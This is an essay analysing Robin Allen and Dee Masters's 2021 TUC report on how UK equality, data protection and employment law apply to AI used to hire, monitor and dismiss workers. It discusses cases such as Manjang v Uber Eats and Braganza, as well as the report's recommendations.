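# "Technology Managing People: The Legal Implications", Robin Allen and Dee Masters's 2021 report for the TUC

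## The report, its authors and its view of the employment relationship

*Technology Managing People: The Legal Implications* is a report by two British barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to recruit, monitor, discipline and dismiss people at work. Labour lawyers call this algorithmic management, in which software makes or shapes decisions about workers that managers used to make. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British trade unions belong, commissioned the report and published it on 25 March 2021, though the executive summary is dated 11 February. Allen and Masters asked how far existing UK law could control the practice. They start from the employment relationship, work through four case studies to 15 conclusions about the law, and end with 17 recommendations. They broadly conclude that existing law can do a good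 deal, but that it has serious gaps and that workers often know too little about the software to use their rights.

### Why the TUC wanted a legal report

The commission originated at the TUC's 2019 annual Congress. On a motion from the union Prospect, the TUC undertook to campaign for workers to have a voice in the introduction of new technology, seek legislation guaranteeing union consultation, and lobby for new law on the "fair use of algorithms in workplace decision-making". Allen and Masters describe the motion as a stand against dehumanisation and alienation. The motion uses neither word and deals mostly with consultation, skills and a fair share of productivity gains, so that argument seems to be more theirs than Congress's.

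The TUC gathered evidence in the summer of 2020 and published the results on 30 November as *Technology managing people: The Worker Experience*. Allen and Masters, who call this the Worker Experience Report, draw on it for much of their evidence and ask readers to read it together with their own report. Of the workers surveyed, 27% had had their communications screened, 13% had experienced desktop monitoring, and 75% thought the law should require employers to consult staff before introducing any new form of monitoring.

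The two monitoring figures come from the TUC's own survey work, which reached 940 workers and union representatives, as the labour lawyer Joe Atkinson explains in *‘Technology managing people’*. The TUC also commissioned an online poll of 2,133 workers in England and Wales, weighted to represent the working population, in which 20% reported monitoring of their devices and 11% monitoring of their phone calls. The questions differ, but the poll is probably the more reliable guide to the whole workforce. Automated discipline was much rarer than monitoring. Among survey respondents, 6% had encountered technology that made or informed a decision to start disciplinary proceedings, and 3% had lost work through it. Atkinson concluded that automated termination was largely confined to platform work. All of these figures could be too low, because 89% of the workers who answered told the TUC that such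 tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, or that they were not sure.

The pandemic made the project urgent. When lockdowns forced people to work from home, some employers introduced new software to monitor them. In August 2020, the public learned that an algorithm had helped to set school-leavers' exam grades. The outcry persuaded Allen and Masters that trust in such systems, already low, had fallen further.

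Allen (then a QC, now a KC) and Masters practise employment, equality and human rights law at Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, and together run the AI Law Consultancy. They first expected AI to matter mainly in the supply of goods and services, but turned to the workplace as its importance there became clear, especially after the pandemic. In 2020 they also worked with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on its review of bias in algorithms. For the TUC report, they worked with a group that included officials of the unions Prospect, UNISON, UCU and GMB. The report is legal advice to a client with its own position, and much of the last chapter covers what the TUC should campaign for.

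### The law in outline

UK employment law has two sources. Judges developed the common law case by case, and it still governs much of the contract between employer and employee. Parliament has added statutes where it thought the common law inadequate. Allen and Masters test three bodies of law against workplace AI:

- equality law, chiefly the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability;
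- data protection law, meaning the UK GDPR (the general data protection regulation that the UK kept after Brexit) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which they read alongside the human right to privacy;
- employment law proper, including the contract of employment, protection from unfair dismissal and the rights of trade unions.

A person's legal protection depends on their employment status. Employees, who work under a contract of employment, have the fullest set of rights. "Workers" in the narrower legal sense must also do their work personally and are not in business on their own account, but their ties to the employer are looser. Many drivers and couriers in the gig economy fall into this group. They have rights against discrimination and rights over their data and privacy, but no protection from unfair dismissal, so Allen and Masters think they are more exposed to badly designed software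 than employees are. The Employment Tribunal, a specialist tribunal that is cheaper and easier to use than the ordinary courts, hears discrimination and unfair dismissal claims but not claims under the UK GDPR.

The report relies heavily on a broad definition of automated decision-making (ADM). Strictly, ADM means a decision made without direct human involvement. Allen and Masters also count cases where a person signs off the machine's output without really considering it, because long repetition has dulled their attention or they assume the machine is right.

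### Trust, explanation and rational decisions

Allen and Masters begin their argument with the employment contract, in which an employee promises to work in return for the employer's promise to pay. The employee must do the work in person and cannot send a friend instead. Allen and Masters infer that employment is a personal relationship and that its legal duties reflect this.

The most important of those duties is an implied term, meaning that it is part of every employment contract even if nobody wrote it down. In *Malik and Mahmud v Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1997) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that an employer must not, without proper cause, act so as to "destroy or seriously damage the relationship of confidence and trust". Lord Steyn explained the term as a balance between the employer's interest in running the business as it sees fit and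 the employee's interest in not being exploited. He also called such terms default rules, which implies that a contract can sometimes override them.

Allen and Masters rely on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Commerzbank AG v Keen* (2006) for the next step in their argument, that employers must often explain their decisions. James Keen ran a trading desk in London and received bonuses of almost €3 million for each of 2003 and 2004. His line manager had recommended a bonus pool of at least 15% of the desk's profits, but the bank settled on about 10%, and Keen sued. Lord Justice Mummery said that an employer with discretion over additional pay ought to tell the employee what factors influenced the decision, who took it and why. He said the explanation should come from the person responsible unless there was good reason otherwise.

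Allen and Masters read this as a duty that "very often" applies when an employer exercises a discretion under the contract. The case supports them less than they suggest. Mummery was discussing bonuses, and he noted that nobody had pleaded or argued the case on trust and confidence. Keen lost his claim for 2003 and 2004 because he could not show that the bank had acted irrationally. The passage on explanations is a senior judge's view of how employers should behave, and the result did not depend on it. Allen and Masters could, however, have made more of Mummery's expectation that a person had taken the decision and could account for it, because an employer that leaves the choice to a scoring system may have no such person.

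The UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015) provides firmer authority for the duty to decide rationally and in good faith. Renford Braganza, chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared from the ship in the mid-Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his death resulted from his own wilful act. An internal investigation team thought suicide the most likely explanation, a manager adopted that view without further enquiry, and BP refused to pay his widow US$230,265. The court found for her by three votes to two, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. Lady Hale reasoned that an employer who decides a question affecting both sides has a conflict of interest, which the imbalance of power in employment makes worse. The employer must therefore consider relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones, and avoid a result that no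 reasonable employer could reach. Lord Neuberger dissented, but Lady Hale recorded that they agreed on the nature of this test, so the dissent does little to weaken it.

Allen and Masters quote Lady Hale on power and on trust but leave out the facts of the BP case, which come closest among these cases to algorithmic management. BP's manager had to decide whether a widow would lose her benefit, and he accepted the view of a team whose aim was to improve safety systems. Lady Hale said he "should not simply have accepted" that view, partly because the team had been working for a different purpose. A manager who dismisses someone because of a score designed for another use is in much the same position.

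The duties bind the employer, so handing the decision to a machine does not remove them. Allen and Masters cite no case in which a court applied *Malik* or *Braganza* to software, but the inference seems sound, because the employer chose the tool and acts on its output. Proving a breach is harder. In *Braganza*, the UK Supreme Court reviewed how BP had reached its decision and did not ask whether it would have decided the same way itself. BP also had to justify its opinion, because it was relying on an exception to a benefit it otherwise owed. Keen, who was challenging an open discretion, had to prove irrationality himself. An employee who objects to an unexplained score will often have the same burden, without being able to see how the score was produced.

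### Which systems count as high-risk

Allen and Masters want to regulate "high-risk" AI and ADM, not every piece of software. They define a system as high-risk if it processes data, usually personal data, in a way that has or could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or job applicant. They borrowed the wording from Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but extended it to cover systems with any degree of human involvement and systems that process no personal data.

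Allen and Masters consider an app that predicts a delivery driver's quickest route harmless, provided that it does not leave drivers overburdened. At the high-risk end, they know of employers who chose staff for redundancy by their scores in automated online interviews, with no human taking part and no explanation of the scores. The route app would presumably become high-risk too if the employer used its predicted times to set targets and discipline drivers who missed them. The label therefore depends on how the employer uses the software, which makes it harder to apply when buying a system. Allen and Masters propose codes of practice for each sector to settle such cases.

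Allen and Masters also blur their definition of high-risk uses. They first define these uses by their effects, then describe them as inconsistent with a relationship of trust and confidence. The two tests differ, because a redundancy exercise can change someone's life and still be fair. The effects test is the workable one and the one that fits their recommendations.

### The five red lines

From this account of employment Allen and Masters derive five limits, which they call "red lines" and urge the TUC to treat as non-negotiable:

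1. Employers may use AI or ADM for important, high-risk decisions only if employees can get a sensible explanation of those decisions and understand it.
2. Employers and their agents must not process the data of employees, workers or applicants in a way that amounts to discrimination under UK law.
3. Workers and their representatives must take part in deciding whether and how the employer uses AI or ADM for important decisions about the workforce.
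4. Present and prospective staff must be able to find out easily, and in plain terms, which systems the employer uses.
5. They must also have enough information about how the systems work to satisfy themselves that their use is accurate, rational, non-discriminatory, proportionate, lawful and ethical.

Allen and Masters argue that each of these rests on "fundamental and essential elements" of the modern employment relationship. That is plainly true of the ban on discrimination, which restates a duty that employers already have. The demand for explanations goes well beyond *Keen*. Mummery wanted employers to give reasons for a discretionary payment, but Allen and Masters would forbid employers to use any system for which reasons could not be given. The two lines on information similarly go beyond *Braganza*, which lets an employee challenge an irrational decision after it is made. They would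 let people inspect the system beforehand and judge it against standards such as "ethical" that no court applies to a contract. Data protection law gives some support here, though Allen and Masters find it inadequate.

The implied term of trust and confidence also does not cover job applicants, because it comes from a contract of employment, which they do not yet have. Equality and data protection law do cover them, but an applicant's right to know how a recruitment system works cannot come from *Malik*, *Keen* or *Braganza*. The legal basis is also uncertain for gig workers. Allen and Masters concede that the mutual obligations are different for gig workers, but argue that these workers need protection more. That is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law already protects them.

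Joint decision-making is the hardest of the five to derive. In the balance he struck in *Malik*, Lord Steyn assumed an employer managing the business as it sees fit, and Lady Hale took the employer to be the decision-maker whose reasoning a court reviews. Neither gave the workforce a part in making decisions. Allen and Masters acknowledge elsewhere that no legislation obliges employers to bargain collectively over AI, and the duty they recommend is to consult, which would leave the final decision with the employer. The idea can be traced more clearly to the 2019 motion and to the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us without us", which they quote in their introduction.

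## Equality law: proving discrimination by an algorithm

The ban on discrimination has the firmest basis in existing law of the five red lines. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on the basis of nine protected characteristics. Allen and Masters conclude that the Act can in principle deal with discriminatory software, but that people can use the Act effectively only if they can find out what the software does.

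### The algorithm as a "provision, criterion or practice"

Allen and Masters expect indirect discrimination to be very important where AI is concerned. Section 19 of the Act applies when a rule that looks neutral works against a protected group. Suppose an employer requires everyone in a certain job to work full time. A woman who challenges the rule must establish four things:

1. The employer applies a "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP) to her, in this case the full-time rule.
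2. The employer applies it, or would apply it, to men as well.
3. It puts women at a particular disadvantage compared with men, because women more often have the main responsibility for childcare.
4. It puts her personally at that disadvantage.

The employer then has a defence if it can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

A woman claiming indirect discrimination only has to show that the employer's provision, criterion or practice (PCP) caused the disadvantage, both to women as a group and to her. She does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, or why the PCP affects women as it does. Lady Hale said so in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Uber's barrister cited the passage in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), an Employment Tribunal case about a courier. Not having to prove the reason helps people who challenge machine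 learning, because there may be nobody who knows why the system prefers one group.

Allen and Masters argue that an algorithm, being a rules-based process, can be a "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP), and that courts would probably treat its training data as one too. They acknowledge that no case had confirmed either point by 2021. The argument about algorithms is stronger, because section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 requires the employer to apply the PCP to the claimant, and an employer applies the trained system to applicants, not the training data. A claimant would lose little by instead using biased data as evidence of why the system causes a disadvantage.

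In the Employment Tribunal case *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), the courier's claim did not depend on whether computer code is a provision, criterion or practice (PCP). His lawyers listed PCPs that described what Uber did or required, such as making couriers pass an identity check to use its app, making them undergo facial recognition, and removing them without a human review of their photographs. The judge accepted that even a one-off act can be a PCP and let the claim continue. The parties settled before a full hearing, so the case did not confirm Allen and Masters's wider argument.

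### Case Study A: the advert that fewer women saw

In the first case study, an employer pays a social media platform to advertise a job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The wording is neutral, but the platform's algorithms, which learn from users' behaviour, show the advert to men 20% more often than to women. Allen and Masters treat the algorithm as one provision, criterion or practice (PCP) and its training data as another. Women are at a disadvantage because they are less likely to see the advert, and a woman who would have applied can show that she was personally disadvantaged.

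The employer and the platform might answer that they wanted to reach as many suitable candidates as possible. They would need to show that this was a legitimate aim, that the algorithm could achieve it, and that using the algorithm was proportionate. It almost never is if a less discriminatory method would work. Allen and Masters think the defence would probably fail because the employer could have advertised in a specialist STEM publication, which anyone can read. But if most of the publication's readers are men, women would still be less likely to see the advert.

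The case study comes from a field test that Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) describe in *Algorithmic Bias?*. They ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries, aimed at both men and women, that offered information about STEM careers rather than a particular job. Facebook displayed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women. Men aged 35 to 44 received about 45% more displays than women of the same age, the largest percentage gap of any age group. The smallest was about 15%, among people aged 18 to 24.

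Lambrecht and Tucker looked for signs that the algorithm had learned to favour men and found none. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, so seeking clicks would not explain showing it to fewer women. The gap in how often men and women were shown the advert was also unrelated to national measures of women's education, employment or equality, although the equality index covered only 42 countries.

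The better explanation seems to be price. Facebook sells each display by auction, and the careers website had set the same maximum bid for both sexes. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, who control much household spending. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the clearest difference between the ages of 25 and 44. An algorithm designed to spend a budget cheaply would therefore show the advertisement to men more often. Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the auctions. They found the same imbalance on Google, Instagram and Twitter in the United States. On Instagram, however, men were also more likely to click, so the algorithm may have learned from those clicks to favour men.

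A section 19 claim could survive this finding because the reason for the disadvantage does not matter. But the training data would no longer be a convincing PCP. A woman would do better to challenge the employer's practice of buying displays through a price-driven auction with a single bid for both sexes. The employer would probably argue that this gets the most views for its money, which is a different defence from the one Allen and Masters expected.

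Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the advert because its rules did not allow employment adverts to exclude either sex. Facebook linked these rules to US discrimination law. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could offer to divide displays equally between men and women. A platform that could do this but chose not to would find its practice hard to justify.

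The study also complicates Allen and Masters's call for transparency. Anyone who inspected the algorithm's code would probably have found instructions to keep advertising costs down and nothing about preferring men. To discover the discrimination, women would have needed figures on who saw the advert.

### Case Study B and the Deliveroo ruling

In the second case study, a company interviews job applicants online and uses software to score their words, facial movements and other data. A disabled man applies for temporary data entry work and scores poorly. His disability affects his face and voice, and he suspects that this lowered his score.

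He could rely on the duty to make reasonable adjustments in section 20 of the Act. If an employer's PCP puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with non-disabled people, the employer must take reasonable steps to avoid it. Allen and Masters suggest an interview with a trained person, face to face or remotely. This duty suits the applicant better than section 19 because he need not prove that the software disadvantages disabled people as a group. The employer could dispute whether the adjustment was reasonable, but a human interview seems a modest request when the job depends on neither facial expression nor voice.

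He would still have to prove that the software put him at a disadvantage. Allen and Masters cite criticism of HireVue, which sold video interviews of this kind. New York's AI Now Institute quoted two authors who wrote that HireVue's method "massively discriminates" against many people with disabilities that affect facial expression and voice. The quotation makes his suspicion plausible, but it contains no test results and could not show what happened in his interview.

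Allen and Masters cite an Italian court decision against an algorithm. On 31 December 2020, the Labour Court in Bologna ruled on an app that Deliveroo used to decide which riders had first access to work. The app divided riders into three priority groups according to scores for reliability and flexibility. They report that it made no allowance for why a rider cancelled late or could not work, such as illness or childcare, and that the court found indirect discrimination. They explain that such a system would disadvantage women, who more often have caring responsibilities that arise at short notice.

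UK and Italian discrimination law share European origins, so the ruling is useful to British claimants, though it does not bind British tribunals. It concerned a scoring rule that was fairly easy to describe. Claimants would have much less evidence to cite against a system that derived its criteria from data.

### When algorithmic bias is direct discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Unlike indirect discrimination, it generally cannot be justified, with age the main exception. An employer with a biased but useful system therefore has a strong incentive to argue that the bias is indirect.

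Most legal writing on algorithms treats their bias as indirect discrimination. In the abstract of a talk at the UT Austin School of Information, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that this view relies on too narrow an idea of direct discrimination, and that some bias in widely used algorithms may be direct. With a fourth author, Weerts, they pursued the point for EU law in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts et al., 2024).

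Suppose a program for sorting CVs learns to mark down graduates of women's colleges. The program isn't given the applicants' sex, but everyone it marks down for this reason is a woman, so it seems artificial to call the criterion neutral. If a tribunal agreed, the employer could not defend the program by showing that it usually picked good workers. It is harder to argue that a criterion isn't neutral when it merely correlates with sex, as gaps in employment do.

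Allen and Masters raise the possibility of a direct discrimination claim only in a footnote on Case Study A. Citing the Supreme Court's decision in *R (Coll) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), they suggest that women suffered direct discrimination because they ran a greater risk than men of missing the advert. This is difficult to assess under the auction explanation, in which the careers website bid the same amount for everyone but its advert reached fewer women because other advertisers were paying more to reach them.

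In the abstract of *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination are best understood as a third form, neither direct nor indirect. That may be a better description, but the Equality Act 2010 has no such category, so a claimant today would be wise to plead both direct and indirect discrimination.

### Proving discrimination without seeing it

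A woman who never saw the advert in Case Study A would not know there was anything to complain about. Even if a male colleague mentions it, she cannot tell whether the algorithm treated women differently. Allen and Masters call it a "major deficiency" that the Equality Act gives her no way to find out before she brings a claim. She could look for academic research or evidence from other lawsuits, or survey members of a STEM organisation about who saw the advert. Data protection law might get her some information, but they think it gives her no adequate right to an explanation.

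Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must first prove facts from which the tribunal could conclude, in the absence of another explanation, that discrimination occurred. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. The disabled applicant in Case Study B might shift the burden by proving that his disability affected his facial movements, that the software scored such movements, and that people with similar qualifications scored much better. Without information from the employer or its supplier, he might be unable to prove these facts.

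Allen and Masters cite *Danfoss*, a European Court of Justice decision about pay, for the principle that a court may infer discrimination from an employer's lack of transparency. UK courts had relied on the decision, and it was still part of UK law in 2021, after Brexit. But in *Meister* the same court held that claimants have no right to disclosure of the unexplained material, though a court might still infer discrimination.

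UK case law sets a further limit. In *D'Silva v NATFHE* (2008), which Uber's lawyers cited in the Employment Tribunal, Mr Justice Underhill warned against treating every failure to provide information as raising a presumption of discrimination. The tribunal must consider whether the particular failure is evidence of the discrimination alleged. If an employer withholds details because its supplier insists on confidentiality, the refusal may be very weak evidence of race or sex discrimination.

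Allen and Masters's fourth recommendation is to reverse the burden of proof completely for high-risk systems, so that the employer would have to prove from the outset that it had not discriminated. The employer in Case Study B would lose unless it produced convincing evidence about the software, so employers would have a strong reason to demand test results before buying. Some employers would struggle to prove this because they hold no data on which applicants are disabled. Allen and Masters do not say how precisely a claimant would have to identify the PCP and the disadvantage. The change would not help women who never learned of the advert, because the burden of proof matters only once someone has brought a claim.

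### Manjang v Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. To get work through the app he had to submit selfies, which either Microsoft software or human reviewers compared with his profile photograph. On 30 April 2021 Uber told him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Uber later told him that he had failed a facial recognition check. Manjang replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a person to compare the photographs. Uber stood by its decision, citing "continued mismatches".

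Manjang claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, arguing that facial recognition makes more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities. Uber then gave a different explanation, which the Employment Tribunal set out in its 2022 decision. According to Uber, unusual login attempts had triggered the suspension in April, and it had restored his account in September 2021 without sending him a message. He had passed all 36 of his computer checks and failed one of seven human checks, in December 2020. Uber later recovered the photograph from that failed check and decided that, although dark, it probably did show him.

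Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, arguing that it had no reasonable prospect of success. Employment Judge Frazer refused in July 2022, because Uber had given Manjang the wrong reasons at the time and the tribunal needed full disclosure to establish what had happened. The judge also let him argue, in the alternative, that the human checks were discriminatory. Uber appealed, and the appeal tribunal paused the case so that Uber could ask the judge to reconsider.

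By the second hearing, in September 2023, Uber had also disclosed a rule it called "McFly", which removed any courier who had four suspicious log-ins and one earlier failed photo check. On Uber's account, Manjang lost his work under this automated rule partly because of a human mistake. The Employment Tribunal again refused to strike out the claim because it was still unclear how far facial recognition had contributed to the decision.

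Uber's lack of transparency helped Manjang continue his claim, but it did not prove discrimination. The tribunal had yet to decide his employment status and had scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, wrote that ethnically biased technology had led to the suspension, but no tribunal had found this. The law firm BCLP pointed out in its *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* that the settlement meant no tribunal would test the question in this case.

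Few couriers could have taken a claim this far. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded it. The driver's solicitors, Bates Wells, said the litigation lasted two and a half years and called the process for challenging AI decisions "fraught with difficulty".

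### Who is responsible?

Manjang sued three Uber companies, one of which argued that it should not be in the case. He did not sue Microsoft, which made the software. In their second conclusion, Allen and Masters describe the "value chain" of an AI system, which includes the people who write the code, supply the training data, sell the product and use its results. An employer may therefore discriminate because of a fault that somebody else introduced, and a claimant may be unable to tell who introduced it.

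The report's fifth recommendation would let claimants sue anyone in the chain in the Employment Tribunal. A defendant would not be liable if it had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent the discrimination. Allen and Masters borrow this defence from section 109(4) of the Equality Act 2010, which makes it available to employers whose employees discriminate. They believe the defence has improved workplace culture since 1975 and would encourage developers to take the same care.

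Suppose the supplier in Case Study B had tested its software on people with facial disabilities, warned the employer about poor results and recommended human interviews for them. If the employer ignored the warning to save money, the supplier would have a good defence and the employer would not. If instead the employer had asked for the results, monitored its own hiring and offered alternatives, but the supplier had hidden the results, the supplier would be liable rather than the employer.

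The proposal works less well if both have taken every reasonable step and the software still discriminates. At present, an employer that applies a discriminatory PCP of its own must justify it, and taking reasonable precautions is not a defence in itself. Allen and Masters would let every actor in the chain, apparently including the employer, use the new defence against "any claim". The applicant could then lose a case he would win under present law. Parliament could avoid this by giving the defence only to suppliers and developers, or by making the employer strictly liable, an option Allen and Masters do not rule out.

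The recommendation also would not cover everyone who contributes to an unfair result. In the Facebook test, retailers made it more expensive to show adverts to women, but they had no part in the careers advert.

### Finding discrimination before a claim

Allen and Masters also want employers to look for discrimination before anyone has to sue. Article 35 of the UK GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The TUC's working group told Allen and Masters that these assessments do not routinely examine discrimination. Under recommendation 7, every assessment would include an equality audit, and employers would publish the results where workers and their representatives could easily find them.

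Such audits could help the women in Case Study A more than a reversed burden of proof would, because they could reveal a problem nobody had suspected. But they would have to measure results, because an auditor who only read the code might well have approved Facebook's algorithm. Counting displays by sex would have revealed the gap.

Recommendation 8 calls for statutory guidance on avoiding discrimination, written jointly by regulators, the TUC and the CBI, an employers' organisation. If Parliament also adopted the "all reasonable steps" defence, the guidance would give tribunals a standard for applying it.

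Recommendation 3 would amend data protection law to state that discriminatory processing is always unlawful. In *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, Allen and Masters had already explored the use of data protection law against discriminatory technology. In the TUC report they call the lack of an express link with equality law a "glaring disconnect" and want a rule without exceptions. However, the rule would adopt the Equality Act's definition of discrimination. Under section 19, a provision, criterion or practice that the employer can justify is not discriminatory, so the rule would not prohibit the processing behind it.

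## Data protection and dismissal law: explanation, monitoring and human review

Unlike the Equality Act, data protection law gives people rights to information about how their data is used. Allen and Masters find that these rights are less helpful than they seem, because the most useful ones depend on exceptions and vague terms that favour the employer.

### Article 22 and the missing explanation

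In 2021 Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated processing. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

Articles 13 to 15 required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only for decisions that fell within Article 22. If a manager took a real part in the decision, this duty did not apply, even if the manager relied heavily on a score. This left a large gap, because fully automated dismissal was rare outside platform work.

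Allen and Masters say that the duty also did not apply when the processing was necessary for the employment contract. This is doubtful, given an example they reproduce from European data protection guidance in which a lender uses a credit score to reject a loan application. The lender is deciding whether to enter into a contract, yet under the guidance it should still explain the score.

The same example supports Allen and Masters's other complaint, that nobody had a right to a personal explanation. The lender can satisfy the guidance by listing the kinds of information it considers, such as the application form, past arrears and public insolvency records, without telling the applicant which of these counted against him. An employee who lost her job because of a score could receive an equally general answer. Recital 71 of the regulation did mention an explanation of the particular decision,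 but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights.

### Did contract cases carry a right to human review?

Allen and Masters claim that an employer relying on the employment contract or its legitimate interests did not automatically have to offer human review. They base this on section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which gave a right to review only where legislation authorised the automated decision.

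Allen and Masters are wrong about contracts, because Article 22(3), which they quote about twenty pages earlier, applied to both the contract and consent exceptions. It required the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Section 14 dealt with decisions authorised by law because Article 22(3) did not cover them.

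Legitimate interests were not among the exceptions in Article 22, so an employer relying on them alone could not lawfully leave an important decision to software. The worker's complaint would have been that the decision was unlawful, rather than that nobody had reviewed it. The gap was again in decisions where a manager had taken some part, because Article 22 gave workers no right to have those reviewed.

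### What the 2025 Act changed

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change does not affect earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The Act removed the general ban, so an employer can now leave an important decision to software on most lawful bases, including its own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely even partly on "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or union membership. For these, the employer needs either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The government called the new rules a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

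In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every important decision made solely by automated processing. The employer must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply whichever exception the employer uses, so the argument about contracts no longer matters.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a broad view of the duty to give information. Its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says employers must explain the specific decision and cannot just repeat a privacy notice. The person affected should learn which aspects of their case influenced the outcome. This is close to the personal explanation Allen and Masters wanted.

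The explanation gap has therefore narrowed for people judged by software alone, although they have lost much of their protection against being judged that way. It has not narrowed for people whose managers take a meaningful part in the decision. The Act does not precisely define "meaningful" involvement, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

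Employers may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it, and applicants would have even less chance of knowing. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably making such decisions. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that employers did not realise this.

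### Explanations, AI registers and trade secrets

Recommendation 1 would put the first red line into law. Employers would have to explain the logic and likely consequences of every high-risk system, and anyone affected could ask for a personal explanation. A worker's right to an explanation would no longer depend on how much a manager was involved in the decision.

Employers would also have to list the high-risk systems they use, both in the written statement of terms that section 1 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires and in a register, updated perhaps once a year. Job applicants, who receive no such statement, could consult the register, as could staff posted to another company's premises. The TUC's working group had told Allen and Masters that privacy notices were hard to find and many workers did not know they existed.

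A worker could learn from a register that her employer scores attendance, but she would need the personal explanation to learn why her own score was low. Allen and Masters cite as a possible model a draft EU directive by Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament. It would make platforms disclose the main factors they use to allocate work, assess it and set pay, and how much each factor counts. An employer could easily do this for a simple attendance score, but would need the supplier's help for a system that had learned its own criteria.

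The supplier might refuse to protect its trade secrets. Recommendation 6 is that no trade agreement should protect intellectual property in a way that undermines workers' rights. Allen and Masters point to the 2020 agreement between the UK and Japan, which stops either government from demanding access to source code as a condition of selling or using software. However, the agreement lets courts and regulators order disclosure for a case or investigation, and few workers would need the code itself to understand a decision. This restriction therefore seems a smaller obstacle than Allen and Masters fear, though it could block a law requiring suppliers to hand over code before selling a product.

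### Case Study C: a photograph every ten minutes

In the third case study, a large employer uses an online tool to allocate tasks, set deadlines and track when staff are active. When the pandemic forces them to work from home, the tool records their hours, their keystrokes per hour and their social media use. It also photographs them through their webcams every ten minutes.

Allen and Masters first apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, home and correspondence. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that people keep some right to privacy at work. A warning from the employer may reduce the privacy they can expect but cannot remove it entirely. Allen and Masters think Article 8 probably applies here because the employees had no choice about working at home.

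The employer would then have to show that the monitoring was lawful, pursued a legitimate aim and was proportionate to that aim. Checking that people are doing their jobs is a legitimate aim, so the result would depend mainly on proportionality. A court would consider whether the employer had told staff about the monitoring, how intrusive and effective it was, what consequences it had for them, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

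Allen and Masters do not predict the outcome, because it depends so much on the facts. On the facts they give, the photographs look very hard to defend. The tool already records when each task is finished, and a picture of someone at a desk is weak evidence of productivity but may show the inside of their home. The record of hours is much easier to justify.

Allen and Masters conclude that Article 8 is "adequate" to protect workers from intrusive technology, but that employers lack binding guidance. Yet they also acknowledge that the Convention places its obligations on the state. A local council worker can sue the council directly under the Human Rights Act 1998, but a private company's worker must find another claim, such as unfair dismissal or a breach of data protection law, and ask the court to take Article 8 into account.

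In *Bărbulescu*, a private company dismissed an employee in 2007 after monitoring his messages. Ten years later he won in Strasbourg, against Romania rather than the company, because the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. Article 8 is a good standard for judges assessing workplace monitoring, but "adequate" is too generous, because many private-sector workers can use the right only indirectly and guidance would not give them a new claim.

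### When is monitoring "necessary"?

The Article 8 argument also depends on data protection law, because monitoring that breaches the UK GDPR is unlawful. The employer in Case Study C needs a lawful basis for the monitoring under Article 6 of the UK GDPR. Consent would rarely provide one, since employees may feel unable to refuse. The employer would probably argue instead that the monitoring was necessary for the employment contract or for its legitimate interests.

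Allen and Masters found very little case law and no binding guidance to prevent employers from reading "necessary for the contract" broadly. If the phrase covered anything that helps an employer check whether staff are doing the work they promised, keystroke counts, social media logs and webcam photographs would all qualify, because each provides some evidence of work. If a court rejected this argument, the employer could claim a legitimate interest in productivity and rely on the same evidence. Allen and Masters thought that logging hours might be necessary, but that photographs every ten minutes might well be unlawful.

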